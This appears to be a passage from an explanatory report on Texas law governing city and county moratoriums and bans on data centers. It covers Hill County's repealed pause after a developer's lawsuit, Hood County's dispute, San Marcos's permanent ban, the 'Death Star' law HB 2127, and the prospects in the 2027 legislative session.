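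A county can act only if a state law grants the power or necessarily implies it. Texas Attorney General *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023) applied this rule to Franklin County, which had drafted a moratorium on solar farms. Supporters relied on laws about county roads and on a statute that lets counties "enforce any law" reasonably necessary to protect public health. The opinion concluded that the road laws covered only the use of roads, and that the power to enforce laws did not include the power to make them. A court would therefore probably find a moratorium based on those statutes invalid. Attorney general opinions do not bind the courts, and this one left open whether a county could rely on another statute.

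Counties have no equivalent of Subchapter E, and most cannot zone. Yet nearly half of the 248 data centers planned in Texas would be outside city limits (Ma, 2026, *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers*).

### A senator's warning to Hood County

A developer wanted to build Comanche Circle, a campus of more than 40 buildings that would draw 5 gigawatts, in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth. The county had a better legal argument for a pause than most counties because a state law lets it regulate development in the watershed of Lake Granbury and the Brazos River. The Hood County Commissioners Court (2026) cited that law in a draft order dated January 29, 2026, which proposed to halt applications for industrial developments.

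On the day of the vote in February, State Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican who chairs the Senate Committee on Local Government, wrote to Attorney General Ken Paxton. He argued that HB 2559 had left counties out because they "lack the legal authority" to impose moratoriums, and he asked Paxton to investigate any county that adopted one. A county attorney brought up the letter at a meeting that reportedly lasted eight hours, and the commissioners then rejected the six-month pause 3-2, according to Funderburk (2026), in *Texas Lawmaker Pours Cold Water on County Moratorium for Data Center*.

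State Representative Shelby Slawson replied that Bettencourt was "technically correct" about counties in general but had overlooked the 1999 watershed law. She said it "expressly" gave Hood County regulatory authority, according to Texas Scorecard's *Lawmakers respond to Hood County data center controversy*. Her argument is plausible, but the power to regulate development does not necessarily include the power to suspend it.

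Later that month the commissioners declined to vote on another moratorium and agreed to ask Paxton for an opinion, KERA News reported. The Texas Secretary of State's *Requests for Opinions* lists their question, with briefs due by March 26. Paxton's office does not appear to have published an answer.

Bettencourt's letter helps Fort Worth and Denton in one respect. If counties cannot legally pause development because HB 2559 applies only to municipalities, a municipality that follows the law's steps should be able to do so.

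### How Hill County lost its pause

Hill County's commissioners voted 3-2 in May to stop new data centers in unincorporated areas for a year, apparently the first such pause by a Texas county. County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the commissioners court, knew of at least eight projects. He had heard about them by word of mouth, because developers do not have to tell the county their plans.

County Attorney David Holmes warned before the vote that the county risked a lawsuit. But Robert Paterson, a land-use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the county was on "good grounds" because its pause had an end date and gave officials time to study public health risks. Those features make a pause reasonable, but they don't give a county the power to adopt one.

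RCM Hill, a developer, filed a federal lawsuit on May 27 against the county, Brassell and the two commissioners who had voted with him. The company had spent more than 16 months and $1 million securing about 800 acres for a data center called Project Aquila, according to Lakelander's *Developer sues over data center moratorium* (2026).

The law firm K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) describes the main claims:

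- The county had no authority to adopt the pause, which was therefore void.
- The pause made the company's rights to buy the land worthless, so the county owed it compensation for taking property.
- The county had acted arbitrarily and denied the company due process.
- The pause interfered with existing contracts, in violation of the Texas Constitution.

Lakelander reported that RCM Hill said the moratorium could expose the county to more than $100 million in potential liability. Many other reports less precisely called this a $100 million lawsuit. The figure is about a hundred times what the company said it had spent, so it presumably includes the value the company expected from the project. For a county of about 35,000 people, $100 million is nearly $2,900 per resident.

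RCM Hill also argued that even a temporary halt would do lasting damage. It would keep Project Aquila out of ERCOT's Batch Zero study, and several potential tenants were already thinking of withdrawing, according to FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit*.

The commissioners repealed the pause on June 4 and replaced it with a checklist that requires developers to submit details about infrastructure, traffic and the resources their projects need (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*). K&L Gates questioned whether the county had the authority to require even that. The repeal came before any court had decided whether a county can adopt a moratorium, and the suit was still active in early June.

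Tom Green County, in West Texas, dropped its own plan because of the suit, according to the legislative tracking firm MultiState. Hays County had backed away in February, when its lawyer Chase Young told commissioners that "if we closed at 3:00, we'd be sued by 4:00," Texas Public Radio's *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* (2026) reported. The county later passed a nonbinding resolution. Despite the suit, Austin County, west of Houston, adopted a pause on AI data centers and large battery installations in July.

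### Would the same suit work against a city?

RCM Hill's first claim would be much weaker against Fort Worth or Denton. A developer would have to argue that the city had used its power wrongly, for example by missing a notice deadline or issuing inadequate findings. Denton's findings are easier to challenge than Fort Worth's because Denton's best evidence concerns electricity, which the statute does not count as an essential public facility.

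A claim for compensation would also be difficult. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, a 2002 case about building around Lake Tahoe, the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium was not automatically a taking of property. Courts weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the nature of the government's action. A Texas city's pause can last at most six months, and the applicant can ask for a waiver. A developer that lost a grid connection or a tenant in that time would have a better case than one that only had to wait.

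The short duration also makes a suit less useful. Denton's first 90 days could end before a judge reached a final decision, although a judge could suspend the pause sooner. Denton also had no data center requests waiting in August, so few companies could show that the pause had harmed them. Core Scientific might be able to, because it has looked for more land, but the city is its landlord and power supplier, so the company has good reasons to avoid suing.

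### What the "Death Star" law forbids

HB 2127, the 2023 law that critics call the "Death Star" bill, bars cities and counties from regulating in a field already occupied by any of eight state codes, unless another statute expressly authorizes the local rule. The codes cover agriculture, business and commerce, finance, insurance, labor, natural resources, occupations and property. For example, a city cannot require private employers to offer paid sick leave.

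Under HB 2127, anyone injured by a local rule may sue, and a trade association may sue on a member's behalf. They must first give the city three months' notice. If a developer had sent notice on December 1, the day Denton adopted its pause, it could not have sued under HB 2127 until March 1, the day the pause's first 90 days end.

Courts have not settled how far the law reaches. Houston challenged it before it took effect, and a Travis County judge declared it unconstitutional in August 2023. The state's appeal kept the law in force. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the judge's ruling, finding that the cities in the case had no dispute with the state that a court could decide. That decision left the law standing but did not settle which local land rules it displaces.

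HB 2127 probably does not displace a pause under Subchapter E. The zoning and moratorium rules are in the Local Government Code, which is not one of the eight codes the law covers. The water and utilities codes are not among the eight either. The law also says that it does not prevent a city from using authority that a statute expressly gives it.

A developer could answer that Subchapter E mostly restricts cities' power to impose moratoriums and doesn't expressly grant it. But the Legislature rewrote the moratorium procedure in 2025, two years after it passed HB 2127, and it would have had little reason to do so if it thought that law had already abolished the power.

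The law can discourage cities from pausing data centers even without a court ruling. Amanda Rodriguez, a San Marcos council member, told Texas Public Radio that the threat alone kept some cities from trying.

### San Marcos chose a permanent ban

San Marcos, between Austin and San Antonio, became the first Texas city to ban data centers when its council voted 4-3 on June 16. The council defined data centers in its land code and barred them from every zoning district. No data center proposals were pending inside the city limits. Earlier in the year, the council had refused to annex a site where a developer wanted to build one.

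| | Pause in Denton or Fort Worth | San Marcos ban |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Subchapter E | Home-rule zoning power |
| Duration | 90 days, or 180 with an extension | Until the council changes it |
| Council vote | Three-fourths of all members | Passed 4-3 |
| Justification | Written findings on grounds in the statute | Consistency with the city's comprehensive plan |
| Main legal risk | Faulty procedure or findings | Excluding a lawful business from the whole city |

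San Marcos passed a permanent ban with fewer votes than it would have needed for a 90-day moratorium. A moratorium there requires votes from six of the seven council members, as it does in Denton.

Bettencourt told Ma that he would challenge the ban. He says that a city may not use zoning to exclude something from the entire city, that no court has ever upheld a ban on any kind of development, and that HB 2127 forbids this one. He also calls it a "de facto ban" that breaks the 180-day limit on moratoriums.

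Land-use experts disagree with him about the 180-day limit because the San Marcos council changed its zoning and did not issue a moratorium. They seem to have the better argument. A moratorium suspends decisions while a city writes its rules, and San Marcos has already written its rule. If every lasting restriction counted as a moratorium, many ordinary zoning rules would expire after six months.

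Bettencourt's objection to a citywide exclusion is harder to dismiss. Paterson thought courts could "theoretically" uphold San Marcos's ban if it fits the city's comprehensive plan, the long-range document that guides its zoning. San Marcos would have to make that argument without a clear Texas precedent, while Denton and Fort Worth can cite a procedure in state law.

Some cities have avoided the problem by restricting data centers without banning them. Lockhart limits them to heavy industrial land in two areas, and Kerrville limits their locations and requires information about cooling and water use. Forney, east of Dallas, requires a permit and 1,000 feet between a data center and any home. Fort Worth and Denton are considering permanent rules of this kind, which should be easier to defend than San Marcos's ban.

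Fort Worth's existing rule on state grid approval may be more vulnerable to legal challenge than its future pause. The council adopted the rule in one evening, without the two hearings and three-fourths vote that Subchapter E requires for a moratorium, and it blocks developers who are waiting for ERCOT's approval. A developer could use Bettencourt's argument to call the rule a de facto moratorium. The city could reply that it still accepts applications from anyone who has the approval, but this would be less convincing if the state stopped granting approvals for a long time.

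### Denton's fracking ban

The Legislature overrode Denton's 2014 ban on hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, before any court ruled on it. Voters adopted the ban just before a regular legislative session, and the Texas Oil and Gas Association and the state's General Land Office sued the city the day after the vote. HB 40, the law that overrode the ban, passed the following May.

Denton adopted its data center pause at a similar point, six weeks before the 2027 session, and the state can again change the law faster than a court can finish a case. HB 40 took effect as soon as the governor signed it, so the Legislature can override a local restriction already in force.

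Still, the fracking ban had no end date, and lawmakers had to act if they wanted to remove it. The pause will expire by the end of May whatever they do. Voters had also adopted the ban by petition, whereas the council followed a procedure that the Legislature wrote. (A petition might not work for data centers anyway. In July, officials in Taylor, northeast of Austin, refused to act on one with more than 1,400 signatures, saying state law does not let voters change zoning. Its supporters have taken the city to court.)

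The state also had a more direct interest in drilling than it has in data centers. The Railroad Commission of Texas issues drilling permits, and the General Land Office manages oil and gas that belong to the state. A ban in Denton could make a state permit useless and cut off public income. No state agency decides where a data center may be located. Mineral owners cannot move their gas to another city, while most data center developers can look for another site.

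HB 40 is probably a better guide to what lawmakers might do to permanent rules. It let cities keep rules on surface matters such as traffic, noise, lights and reasonable setbacks, as long as the rules were commercially reasonable and did not effectively prohibit drilling. Under a similar law for data centers, Fort Worth could probably keep a noise limit and a 350-foot setback. San Marcos would lose its ban, and Denton might lose some of its freedom to refuse a permit.

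### What the 2027 session could change

The Texas Constitution generally keeps lawmakers from passing bills in the first 60 days of a session, unless the governor declares the subject an emergency. In 2027 the 60th day is March 12, and Denton's first 90-day pause will be over by then. An extension of that pause, or Fort Worth's planned pause from late February to late May, would overlap with the months when most bills pass.

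To end a pause early, a bill would have to take effect at once, which requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who wants a statewide moratorium, could veto it, and lawmakers would need another two-thirds vote to override her. HB 2559 passed with more than two-thirds in 2025, but many members have since heard from angry constituents. A law that limits future pauses is much more likely than one that ends these two.

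Lawmakers have been able to file bills for the session since November 9 and can do so freely until March 12. The most prominent data center bill so far, Senator Joan Huffman's repeal of the sales tax exemption, would not change cities' powers. No bill to restrict or expand city moratoriums has yet attracted similar attention.

The preparatory hearings have also mostly covered other matters. In May, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and House Speaker Dustin Burrows had told their chambers to weigh the economic benefits of data centers against their effects on communities, water and power. At one hearing, lawmakers worried that more projects would win tax breaks or use scarce water before the Legislature could act, according to E&E News' *Texas data center critics push for special session*. The PUC is expected to ask for wider authority over the industry,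 according to Troutman Pepper Locke. If lawmakers grant it, they will have to decide how much authority to leave to the cities.

Bettencourt has said that when local officials overuse their powers, courts or lawmakers eventually respond. If he still leads his committee in January, he will be well placed to draft any such legislation. Kayla Landeros, a land law professor at Baylor University, told Ma that lawmakers would probably either give counties more authority or take away cities' power to adopt bans like San Marcos's.

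Burrows wrote HB 2127, but he has reason to be careful about a bill to abolish city moratoriums, because it would now take a power away from voters in his own district. He represents Lubbock, whose council began the procedure for its own 90-day pause in September (Larned, 2026, *Lubbock takes first step toward data center moratorium*).
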